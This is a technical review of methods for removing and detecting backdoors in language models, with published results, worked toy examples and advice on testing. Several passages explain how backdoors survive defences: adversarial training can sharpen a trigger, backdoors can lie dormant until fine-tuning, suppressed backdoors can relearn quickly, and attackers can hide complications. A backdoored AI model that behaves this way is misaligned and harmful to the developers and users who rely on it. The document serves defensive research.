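Suppose a backdoored model misbehaves on 98% of prompts with the exact trigger and on 40% of prompts with one trigger word changed (both figures are invented). A search for the trigger finds many of these near-misses but never the trigger itself, and the developer trains the model to answer the near-misses properly.

The model can fit this new data by losing the backdoor or by learning to tell the exact trigger from near-misses. In the second case, misbehaviour on near-misses falls to 0% while the attack success rate (ASR) stays at 98%. The developer can't tell the two cases apart, because the search stops working in both.

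According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, adversarial training in the sleeper agent study sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better and so to hide the behaviour more effectively. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, describe the result as a strengthened backdoor. But the training never included the exact trigger, so the backdoor more likely became narrower.

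Some backdoors are broader from the start. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also drew harmful answers from backdoored models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. A search for inputs that activate the backdoor is much more likely to succeed on such a model, and training on the words it finds might weaken the response to the real trigger too. Adversarial training is most dangerous when the model already separates the trigger sharply from similar text, or has enough capacity to learn to.

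### Changing activations instead of prompts

Latent adversarial training (LAT) changes the model's activations, the lists of numbers that one layer passes to the next, instead of searching for trigger text. A triggered prompt puts the activations into a particular state, and a defender may be able to reach a similar state by slightly changing the activations of a clean prompt.

To write this down, split the model at a chosen layer. The first part, f, turns a prompt x into activations, and the second part, g, turns the activations into an output. The desired answer is y, and δ is a change whose size may not exceed ε. The two kinds of training then minimise the following quantities, averaged over the training examples:

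- adversarial training: the maximum over δ of loss(g(f(x + δ)), y)
- latent adversarial training: the maximum over δ of loss(g(f(x) + δ), y)

Each round of training first searches for the perturbation δ that most harms the model's answer, then updates the weights so that the model gives the desired answer despite δ.

The two-weight toy model shows why this could work. Clean training never changed its trigger weight, because the trigger detector reads 0 on clean prompts. Suppose that LAT may raise the detector's reading by up to 1. The most damaging change raises it to exactly 1, as the trigger would, so the trigger weight now affects the loss and training can lower it. With the same learning rate of 1:

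| Latent adversarial steps | Shared weight | Trigger weight | German with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.0 | 8.0 | 98% |
| 1 | −5.0 | 7.0 | 88% |
| 2 | −5.9 | 6.1 | 57% |
| 3 | −6.4 | 5.6 | 30% |

Clean training took 8,000 steps to reach about the same rate. LAT's speed depends on the size limit, though, and it needs about 430 steps if it can raise the reading by at most 0.25. The search for δ is also trivial in the toy model, which has only one activation to change. A real layer has thousands, and the most damaging change may have nothing to do with the backdoor.

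In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested the method on Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model. They planted eight backdoors, each of which made the model answer a keyword with a nonsensical string, using 25 poisoned examples per backdoor. They then trained the model on 10,000 acceptable examples in three ways: with LAT, with worst-case changes to the word embeddings (the numbers that represent the input text), and with random changes to the activations.

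The results depended on the clean data. With one public dataset, LAT balanced forgetting the backdoors against keeping ordinary performance better than embedding changes did. With another dataset and the same eight backdoors, embedding changes did better. In some configurations, all three methods made the model more likely to produce the planted strings. One of the three, random changes, involves no search for damaging inputs, so that search can't be the only cause of the increase. Clean gradients that happen to agree with the backdoor's gradient could also cause it.

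In image classifiers, LAT improved the trade-off 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did when the trigger was a patch pasted onto the image. The advantage was 1.5% when the trigger was a natural feature of the image, and 1.0% in a text classifier.

This version of LAT requires only clean examples, but the defender must choose a layer and a size limit. Casper and colleagues tried several layers and kept the ones that gave good clean and robust performance. They found LAT less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and saw no principled way to choose the size limit.

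### Aiming at a suspected behaviour

Targeted LAT narrows the search by using a guess at the target behaviour. Instead of looking for any damaging change, it looks for the δ that makes a particular bad answer, ỹ, most probable:

minimum over δ of loss(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

The defender then trains the model to give the good answer y while that change is in place. Sheshadri and colleagues applied this method to five models whose makers had planted jailbreak backdoors by corrupting their RLHF. They ran 1,024 steps of DPO, with and without targeted LAT, on a public dataset of preferred and rejected answers about harmlessness. The harmful examples came from that dataset rather than from the backdoored models, so they only approximated the target behaviour.

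A separate reward model scored the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. These are the average scores on prompts containing the trigger, for four of the models:

| Model | Before | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO with LAT and guessed triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| B | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| C | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| D | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

Plain DPO helped models A, B and D more than Sheshadri and colleagues suggest when they describe it as giving little or no improvement. But LAT did far better in every case. With LAT, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were less than one percentage point lower than with DPO alone, and no training run took more than 12 hours.

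However, the trigger still lowered scores after DPO with LAT. Models B, C and D averaged about 3.9 to 4.0 on prompts without the trigger, and 1.1, 3.9 and 1.5 points less with it. These averages also don't show how many individual answers were still harmful.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the sleeper agent problem, but their results support a narrower claim, because harmful answers are an easy target behaviour to guess and public datasets contain plenty of examples. Training against harmful chat answers might have no effect on a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code or leak credentials. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes the result more cautiously, as evidence that specialised removal can reduce risk under a defined threat model.

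All the models in these tests had fewer than 10 billion parameters. Later work on LAT has studied other topics. For example, *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) examines how LAT affects the way models represent refusal. There appear to be no newer tests on planted backdoors.

### Training for consistency between layers

Another approach assumes something about how backdoors work inside the model instead of what they do. Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, observed that a clean model's activations change smoothly from one layer to the next, while a trigger in a backdoored model causes abrupt changes, mostly in the early and middle layers. They measure the abruptness with a consistency loss:

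consistency loss = average of (1 − cosine similarity between the activations of neighbouring layers)

Training alters the embeddings of clean text by a small amount in the direction that raises this loss, which imitates the disturbance a trigger might cause. It then minimises:

ordinary language-modelling loss + α × consistency loss on the altered input

The weight α sets how much consistency counts. The method is based on the idea that a trigger's effect has to grow as it passes through the network. If each of 32 layers enlarged a disturbance by 10%, it would be about 21 times as large at the end (1.1³²). Keeping neighbouring layers consistent is meant to prevent this growth. The mathematical argument has a gap, because neighbouring layers can have similar activations on the training examples and still amplify disturbances on other inputs, so the case for the method rests mainly on experiments.

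Min and colleagues planted five kinds of backdoor in each model for each of two target behaviours, steering the sentiment of answers and refusing to answer. They then compared ordinary clean fine-tuning with consistency training, using 100 clean examples for both. The table gives the average ASR over the five backdoors:

| Model and target behaviour | Before | Clean fine-tuning | Consistency training |
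|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, sentiment | 33% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Llama-2 7B, refusal | 84% | 66% | 5% |
| Llama-2 13B, sentiment | 57% | 30% | 2% |
| Llama-2 13B, refusal | 90% | 63% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B, sentiment | 53% | 43% | 2% |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | 85% | 78% | 2% |

The 84% is the mean of the five individual rates, but the paper prints 92%. Min and colleagues also state that their method consistently brings ASR below 5%, but their results include rates of 20% and 25%. They report that raising α cut the 20% rate to below 3%. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would see neither figure and have no reason to raise α.

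Of the methods here, consistency training requires the least from the defender. It takes 100 clean examples and under four minutes on one graphics processor, with no reference model and no guess at the trigger or target behaviour. However, it left models less able than clean fine-tuning did on a conversation benchmark scored from 0 to 10. Mistral models with the refusal backdoors averaged 5.18 before treatment, 5.11 after clean fine-tuning and 4.54 after consistency training. Llama-2 7B models with sentiment backdoors rose from 2.51 to 3.77 after consistency training and to 5.27 after clean fine-tuning.

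Min and colleagues did not test the method against attackers who know about it. They acknowledge that such an attacker might plant a backdoor that disturbs the layers less.

### Reconstructing the trigger

If a defender could recover the trigger, they could train against it directly. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) does this for text classifiers. It first identifies the attacker's target label by training a model on the poisoned data and observing how the poisoned examples behave. It then uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write triggers that push inputs towards that label, and retrains the classifier on texts containing those triggers with their correct labels. The first step requires the poisoned data, so someone who has only the model's weights can't do it.

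Recovering the trigger accurately is hard even in classifiers, which have few possible target behaviours. *CSO-LLM* (2026) compared several reconstruction methods on models of up to a few billion parameters. Some earlier methods recovered a one-token trigger for certain combinations of model, dataset and poisoning rate but failed for others. The gap between them and the paper's own method was largest for a three-token trigger phrase.

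The search is harder when the backdoor's output is free-form text, because the defender doesn't have a short list of outputs to test. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) searched for the trigger in an open 7B reconstruction of a sleeper agent. The top-ranked group of prompts closely resembled the trigger, but none of them set off the backdoor. An investigator can use such near-misses to decide where to look, but training against them recreates the conditions in which adversarial training can backfire.

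A scanner from Microsoft has come closer, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis*. It works without advance knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour, and it only runs the model, so it doesn't reduce the model's ability. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. For backdoors that write insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models. A clean scan is therefore useful evidence that a model has no backdoor, but it isn't proof, especially for a model much larger than those tested.

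Sheshadri and colleagues repeated plain DPO with approximate triggers that a red team had reconstructed. The average safety score improved clearly in two of the five models, from −8.7 to −4.2 and from −1.3 to 0.6. In the other three it changed by 0.3 points or less. The approximate triggers did no clear harm, but they helped much more when combined with LAT.

Even when the trigger is known, the choice of training method matters. Gradient ascent, a common unlearning method, raises the loss on the attacker's chosen output. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) reports that this often leaves the trigger active but attached to a different label. Its method instead trains the model to give the same output with and without the trigger, which requires pairs of clean and triggered inputs.

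### Displacing the unknown trigger with a known one

A defender can also try to overwrite an unknown backdoor by planting one of their own. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* tested a procedure in which the defender fine-tunes the model to give a harmless response to a trigger they have chosen, then trains it to unlearn this new backdoor.

Across 115 experiments, the first step erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the unlearning step removed almost all the rest. No original backdoor persisted when its trigger was the same type as the defender's. A defender doesn't know the original type, so they can't deliberately match it, but they could try several.

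An attacker can make removal harder by planting more than one backdoor. When a model had up to four, the defender's fine-tuning erased only about 36% of them. But unlearning one known backdoor in a group also removed 52 of the 60 others, or 87%. The 95% interval for that rate is about 76% to 93%, so a sizeable minority could survive.

### Defences outside the setting they were built for

The defences so far have mostly done well in experiments run by the people who developed them. Li and colleagues re-tested a range of defences on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters in their 2026 survey of fine-tuning security. They sorted attacks and defences by whether they act before, during or after fine-tuning, and ran five experiments that paired an attack from one phase with a defence from another.

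Three of the five used the long-trigger jailbreak backdoor of Cao and colleagues, and two of these tried to remove it. One tried Antidote, which scores weights by their importance to harmful answers and removes the highest-scoring ones. The other tried Safe LoRA, which compares a model's original and safety-trained versions and pulls a suspect adapter towards the difference between them. This second method needs both reference versions to be trustworthy. Li and colleagues had also tried a short round of refusal training on the same backdoor, which the table includes for comparison. Each cell gives ASR before and after:

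| Model | Refusal training | Antidote | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 84% → 86% | 94% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama 3B | 96% → 100% | 64% → 98% | 74% → 62% |
| Llama 3B, instruction-tuned | 82% → 88% | 84% → 44% | 80% → 70% |
| Qwen 4B | 64% → 72% | 70% → 70% | 62% → 36% |
| Qwen 4B, instruction-tuned | 56% → 6% | 4% → 6% | 8% → 0% |

Each figure is based on 50 test prompts, so only a few of these improvements are clearly larger than sampling error. These include the drops from 56% to 6%, 84% to 44% and 62% to 36%, but not the drops of 10 and 12 points under Safe LoRA.

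Antidote also made the 3B base model comply with more harmful requests that had no trigger, up from 4% to 88%. Part of this rise may come from the scoring, which counted any answer without refusal words as compliance. A model that pruning had reduced to nonsense would have scored as fully compliant.

Defences did no better in the other cross-phase experiments. Safe LoRA lowered the ASR of a poisoned adapter by at most four percentage points, leaving it between 87% and 93%. In the third experiment with the jailbreak backdoor, BEAT, a detector that had almost perfectly separated triggered from clean inputs in its developers' tests, flagged at most 2% of triggered inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate. In the fifth experiment, Li and colleagues hardened clean models and then planted a backdoor in the embedding layer, which still worked on 98% to 100% of triggered inputs. That experiment tested whether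 defences prevent planting, so it has little bearing on whether an existing backdoor survives.

Li and colleagues conclude that defences built for one phase rarely work against attacks from another. Five pairings in small models aren't enough to establish a general rule, but a plausible reason for the failures is that each method targets backdoors in a particular place. Safe LoRA, for example, corrects adapter weights, so it can't reach a backdoor in the embedding layer. When Li and colleagues tried it on six models with such backdoors, ASR fell to 0% in one, to 51% and 80% in two others, and hardly at all in the remaining three.

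Even a defence suited to the attack worked much better on one model than another. Of the methods Li and colleagues tested, BEEAR most resembles targeted LAT. It finds one change to the model's internal representations that draws out harmful answers to many prompts, then trains the model to behave safely with that change in place. BEEAR cut the jailbreak backdoor's ASR from 52% to 0% in the Qwen base model, but only from 88% to 55% in the 3B Llama base model. The model itself generates the examples of safe behaviour that BEEAR trains it towards, and Li and colleagues suggest that a model with weak refusals generates poor ones.

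The variation in starting rates is another reason for caution. The instruction-tuned Qwen model began with an ASR of 56%, 21%, 8% or 4% for the same attack, depending on the experiment. A starting rate of 4% leaves a defence almost nothing to remove, so it is a much weaker test than 56%.

A developer could get more relevant evidence by planting a harmless backdoor with a known trigger in a copy of the inherited model and measuring the ASR before and after the defence. If the defence fails on that backdoor, it probably can't be relied on for the model. Success would be weaker evidence, since a supplier may have planted a stronger backdoor or put it elsewhere in the weights.

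## A backdoor that is silent and a backdoor that is gone

Planting a harmless backdoor in a copy of a model shows whether a defence silences that backdoor, but not whether the defence removes it. Training has erased a backdoor if the model behaves and learns like one that never had it. Training has only suppressed the backdoor if the link between trigger and target behaviour is still in the weights but no longer determines the output. The attack success rate can be zero in both cases.

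After 8,000 steps of clean training, the backdoored version of the two-weight toy model has a shared weight of −9 and a trigger weight of 8, so it answers 27% of triggered prompts in German. A version that never had the backdoor has the same shared weight after the same training but a trigger weight of 0, so it answers 0.01% of them in German. If the test always takes the more probable language, both versions have an ASR of 0%. When both are then trained on triggered prompts with German answers, at a learning rate of 0.1, German becomes the more probable language after 8 steps in the backdoored version and after 50 in the other.

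A suppressed backdoor can also return without any triggered examples. This happened when the Llama team trained its pirate-speaking models to talk normally again, and it happens in the toy model when a developer removes an adapter that was counteracting a frozen base.

### Traces that remain when ASR is low

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) looked for suppressed backdoors in image classifiers. They applied five published removal methods, all of which reduced ASR to a very low level. They then retrained each treated model for five passes on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. These were less than 1% of the triggered images used to plant the backdoor.

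The backdoor came back quickly after all five methods. Two of the methods with the best original results had the largest rebounds, with attack success rate (ASR) recovering by about 82% and 85% on average. Classifiers that had never had the backdoor kept a low ASR after the same retraining on a few triggered images, so those images weren't enough to plant a new one. ASR also stayed low in models that the researchers had treated by training them on images with the real trigger and correct labels.

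Min and colleagues attribute this to how far each treatment moved the weights. Training with the real trigger moved the model further from its backdoored starting point in the direction that matters for the backdoor, so a short retraining couldn't restore the backdoor. They built a defence that uses a reconstructed trigger to keep pushing the weights in this direction, and retraining mostly failed to restore the backdoor in the resulting models.

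Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, measured the traces directly. They picked out the neurons that respond most to the trigger and compared their activations on triggered inputs across three models: the backdoored one, the same model after a defence, and a clean one. If S is a model's similarity to the backdoored model at one layer, with 1 for identical activations, their coefficient is:

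backdoor existence = average over layers of (S of defended model − S of clean model) ÷ (1 − S of clean model)

If a layer's similarity to the backdoored model were 0.8 in the defended model and 0.3 in the clean one, the layer would contribute 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.71, to the coefficient. A value of 0 means that the defended model resembles the backdoored one no more than the clean model does. In the experiments, the coefficient stayed high in defended models whose ASR was close to zero. It may be high partly because a defended model is derived from the backdoored one and the clean model isn't. Retraining is more convincing evidence because it shows that the traces can still produce the behaviour.

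### When the test counts only one exact sentence

ASR can also be low because the tester's definition of the target behaviour is too narrow. A researcher posting on an online forum repeated a published attempt to remove a backdoor from two chat models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama-2 7B. The backdoor made them answer any triggered prompt with one fixed sentence of refusal. There were two removal methods, neither of which involves further training:

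- Switching off the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that contribute most to the backdoor.
- Averaging those heads' outputs on triggered prompts into a "backdoor vector", and subtracting it from the activations at one layer.

The original test counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained the exact sentence. The researcher had another language model sort the answers to 256 triggered prompts into good, strange, wrong and refused, and checked 280 of its decisions by hand. It was right about 95% of the time. The apparent success of both methods shrank:

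| Model and method | Reduction in ASR, exact sentence | Reduction after re-scoring the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, heads switched off | about 30% | 1% |
| Llama-2, vector subtracted | 95% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5, vector subtracted | 75% | 28% |

Much of the difference came from refusals worded slightly differently. With 32 heads switched off, 58 of Llama-2's 256 answers were variations on the fixed sentence, and the original test had counted these as cures. The choice of layer also changed, because subtracting the vector at layer 20 of Llama-2 gave the lowest ASR, but subtracting it at layer 11 produced ten times as many good answers.

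The re-scored figures for the vector compare the share of good answers with the share the model should give when nothing is wrong:

behavioural ASR = 1 − (good answers after removal ÷ good answers expected)

For Llama-2 this is 1 − (30.5% ÷ 65.6%), or about 54%. The figure can include bad answers caused by damage from the removal, so it isn't the share of prompts on which the backdoor still fires. A model that produced only nonsense would score 100%. The refusals are better evidence that the backdoor survived, and the drop in good answers is better evidence that the repaired model isn't fit for use. Switching off heads also did some of this damage on ordinary prompts.

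### Backdoors that fine-tuning switches on

A backdoor can also be silent by design. Li, Wang and colleagues built one that does nothing until the developer fine-tunes the model (*Dormant Backdoor*, AAAI 2026). They worked with CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, and used it to classify photographs. The trigger is a change to the image too faint to notice.

Before releasing the model, the attacker uses other data to simulate the developer's later fine-tuning, and adjusts the weights so that the backdoor is inactive at first but works after the simulated fine-tuning. The backdoor can also activate when the developer fine-tunes on data the attacker has never seen, because fine-tuning on different datasets changes a model in partly similar ways.

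A variant of the toy model shows how clean training can do the attacker's work. Suppose that the score of a triggered prompt is −8 minus the shared weight, instead of 8 plus the shared weight. Clean prompts score as before, so clean training lowers the shared weight exactly as it did in the original:

| Clean steps | Shared weight | German without trigger | German with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
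| 0 | −4.0 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | −7.0 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 2,900 | −8.0 | 0.03% | 50% |
| 8,000 | −9.0 | 0.01% | 73% |

At release the trigger has no effect. In the earlier formula, the inner product of the clean and backdoor gradients is positive (about 0.018), so each clean training step also trains the backdoor.

In the experiments on CLIP, the attack success rate (ASR) was below 1% before fine-tuning and above 99% after it on all five datasets, whether or not the attacker had used a related dataset. On one dataset, the same fine-tuning raised the dormant backdoor's ASR from 0.1% to 99% and lowered an ordinary image backdoor's from 91% to 4.5%. ASR never fell below 94% when the researchers varied the developer's method, optimiser, learning rate and length of training. Seven detection methods missed the backdoor. Li and colleagues explain that these methods look for a backdoor that already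 works, which is a good reason to run them again after fine-tuning.

A related attack on language models is less reliable. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, built models with up to 3 billion parameters whose hidden behaviour needs no trigger in the input, because fine-tuning itself switches it on. In an appendix they tie the behaviour to a keyword, which makes it a backdoor in the usual sense. In their main test, the models advertised a brand after 2,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. The table gives the share of answers that contained the brand name:

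| Developer's data | Llama 1B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (model as released) | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| General instructions | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Programming | 11.3% | 47.2% |
| Maths | 27.5% | 65.3% |
| Medical questions | 48.3% | 43.8% |

Models without the hidden behaviour stayed at or below 0.1% after the same training. General instructions probably failed to switch on the hidden behaviour because they teach the model how to answer ordinary questions, which directly conflicts with the advertising.

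In another test, the hidden behaviour was compliance with harmful requests. At release, a backdoored 3B Llama model complied with 3.1% of them, slightly less than the original model's 4.4%. After fine-tuning on maths, the backdoored model complied with 94.7% and the original with 24.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals by itself, so a developer needs that comparison to notice anything unusual.

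Gloaguen and colleagues' results for the 1B model are mixed, although they describe the attack as strongly robust to the developer's choices. On medical questions, the advertising rate averaged 43.6% after full fine-tuning and 8.8% after LoRA. At three other learning rates, it never exceeded 4.8% on any dataset. In CLIP, by contrast, LoRA activated the dormant backdoor slightly better than full fine-tuning did. Neither result shows what would happen in a language model of the size companies deploy.

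### Odd outputs on tasks the attacker never chose

A backdoor can also survive in an altered form. In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in four older language models, including BERT and GPT-2, by training them to give a chosen label to film reviews that contained the trigger. They then adapted the models to unrelated tasks, such as sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. None of these tasks has the attacker's label, so the models cannot show the original target behaviour.

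The trigger still had a strong effect. In one BERT model, 99.88% of triggered entries went into the category for animals, whatever their subject, while clean entries were spread over all 14. The researchers call such effects backdoor complications. They measured them with the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the trigger:

KL = sum over labels of P × ln(P ÷ Q)

Here P is a label's share of the outputs on triggered inputs, and Q is its share on clean ones. A 1.3-billion-parameter model that judged whether posts described real disasters split clean inputs evenly between two labels, but gave 98.8% of triggered inputs the same label. The divergence is 0.988 × ln(0.988 ÷ 0.5) + 0.012 × ln(0.012 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.63. The maximum is 0.69 when clean outputs are split evenly between two labels.

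This seems to happen because the backdoored model represents triggered texts as a tight group, far from everything else. A new classifier on top of the model tends to put the whole group under one label, and the choice of label can look arbitrary. But Zhang and colleagues trained only this new classifier and froze the inherited model, so downstream training could not have changed the weights that carry the backdoor. Their results don't show that complications would survive full fine-tuning.

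One published defence almost eliminated the complications, but it also reduced the model's accuracy on its original four-way news classification task from 92% to 27%, barely better than guessing.

Complications could help a defender, since a word that sends every text to one label is easy to notice once someone tries it. But *The Ripple Effect* also showed that an attacker can largely suppress complications without weakening the backdoor on its intended task. A follow-up from the CISPA research centre in Germany, *Backdoor Complications* (2026), found them to be widespread across three models and 15 datasets, and reports that an attacker can suppress them even on tasks unknown in advance. A defender who finds no complications therefore has only weak evidence that the model is clean, though finding one is strong evidence of a backdoor.

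### Testing when the trigger is known

In a planted trial, unlike with an inherited backdoor, the tester knows the trigger and has a model to compare with. The developer makes two copies of the inherited model, plants a harmless backdoor in one, and gives both the same downstream training. If planting the backdoor also required ordinary examples, the second copy should get those too, so that the copies differ only in the backdoor.

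The first measurement is the probability of the target behaviour. Zhan and colleagues' backdoor strength is one such measure, and it works as well after downstream training as before. A tester can compute the probability of the target text directly, without waiting for the model to produce it. Suppose that these are the natural logarithms of that probability (all four are invented):

| Model after downstream training | With trigger | Without trigger | Difference |
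|---|---|---|---|
| Planted copy | −9 | −30 | 21 |
| Unplanted copy | −38 | −39 | 1 |

In the planted copy, the target text has a probability of e⁻⁹, or about 1 in 8,100, after the trigger. It would not appear in about 99% of tests with 100 prompts, so the measured ASR would usually be zero. But the backdoor has left a large trace, because the trigger makes the text about 1.3 billion times (e²¹) more probable in this copy and less than three times more probable in the other.

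This measure covers only one exact text, so it would miss the reworded refusals that made the Llama-2 test misleading. The tester should also let the model answer each prompt freely several times and classify the answers by behaviour. If the behaviour has a 1% chance on each attempt, one attempt on each of 100 prompts will miss it 37% of the time, while ten attempts on each will almost never miss it. The attempts must use random sampling, because a model that always picks the most probable token gives the same answer each time it receives the same prompt.

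Tests should also place the trigger at several positions in the input, since position can change the attack success rate a great deal. They should include slight variations of the trigger too, because Zhu and colleagues found that these could activate backdoors that no longer responded to the original.

The last test is relearning. The tester trains both copies on the same few triggered examples with the target behaviour, measures ASR after every step or two, and then discards the copies. If the planted copy reaches a given ASR much sooner, downstream training suppressed the backdoor without erasing it. Learning at the same speed is good evidence of erasure, though a noisy comparison could miss small traces.

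A relearning test can distinguish a silent backdoor from one that is gone only if its training steps are small enough. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) ran such a test on a secret that a model had memorised and researchers had then suppressed by editing its weights. The secret returned after one to three training steps, depending on which part they edited. The unedited model took two steps, so the steps were too coarse to rank the edits. The paper also gives no step count for a model that never knew the secret. That comparison would show how much of the speed came from memory.

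In the same experiment, training on related text that didn't contain the secret failed to bring it back within 50 steps, so a suppressed behaviour may stay silent as long as later data contains nothing like it. The danger for a developer is greatest if a few poisoned examples get into a later dataset, because a model that still has traces of the backdoor needs far fewer of them to relearn it. A rise in ASR during later training, like those that some agents showed during reinforcement learning, would be a reason to run a relearning test if it is larger than sampling error.

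### When nobody knows the trigger

Without the trigger, a developer can't measure the probability of the target behaviour or how quickly the model relearns it. Testing the downstream training on a backdoor the developer plants itself is still useful, but the result is only an upper limit on how well that training would work against a supplier's backdoor.

Testing again after fine-tuning catches behaviours that fine-tuning activates, unless they also need an unknown trigger. In the experiments of Gloaguen and colleagues, the behaviour appeared after a few hundred steps, so a short trial run may be enough. They also suggest adding random noise to the weights or storing them at lower precision (quantisation), which both take less computation. These checks change the weights slightly, as fine-tuning does, and may activate the behaviour before any training.

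Unlearning a known backdoor can remove an unknown one, but only if the two are similar in certain ways. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) tested this in an 8B Llama model with several kinds of backdoor. Removing one that switched the language of the answer also weakened one that changed the letter case, and vice versa. But in one class of backdoors, the attack success rate stayed near 100% when the researchers removed backdoors of every other class. They hypothesize that removal transfers when both backdoors require similar changes to the weights. A developer can't check this for a backdoor nobody has found.

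*LoRA as Oracle* (2026) offers a more direct method for classifiers. It trains a small adapter to identify the attacker's target label, then uses the same adapter to repair the model, without needing triggered data. The backdoor was compact enough for this repair in about 71% of the settings tested, and the method falls back on clean fine-tuning for the rest. It doesn't carry over directly to chat models, which answer in free text.

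Searching for odd words or phrases won't find every trigger either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* includes a test backdoor that responds to an obsessive tone about a fictional series but not to ordinary discussion of it. To look for such triggers, a tester has to vary the tone and intent of prompts as well as their wording, and judge whether the answers fit the questions.
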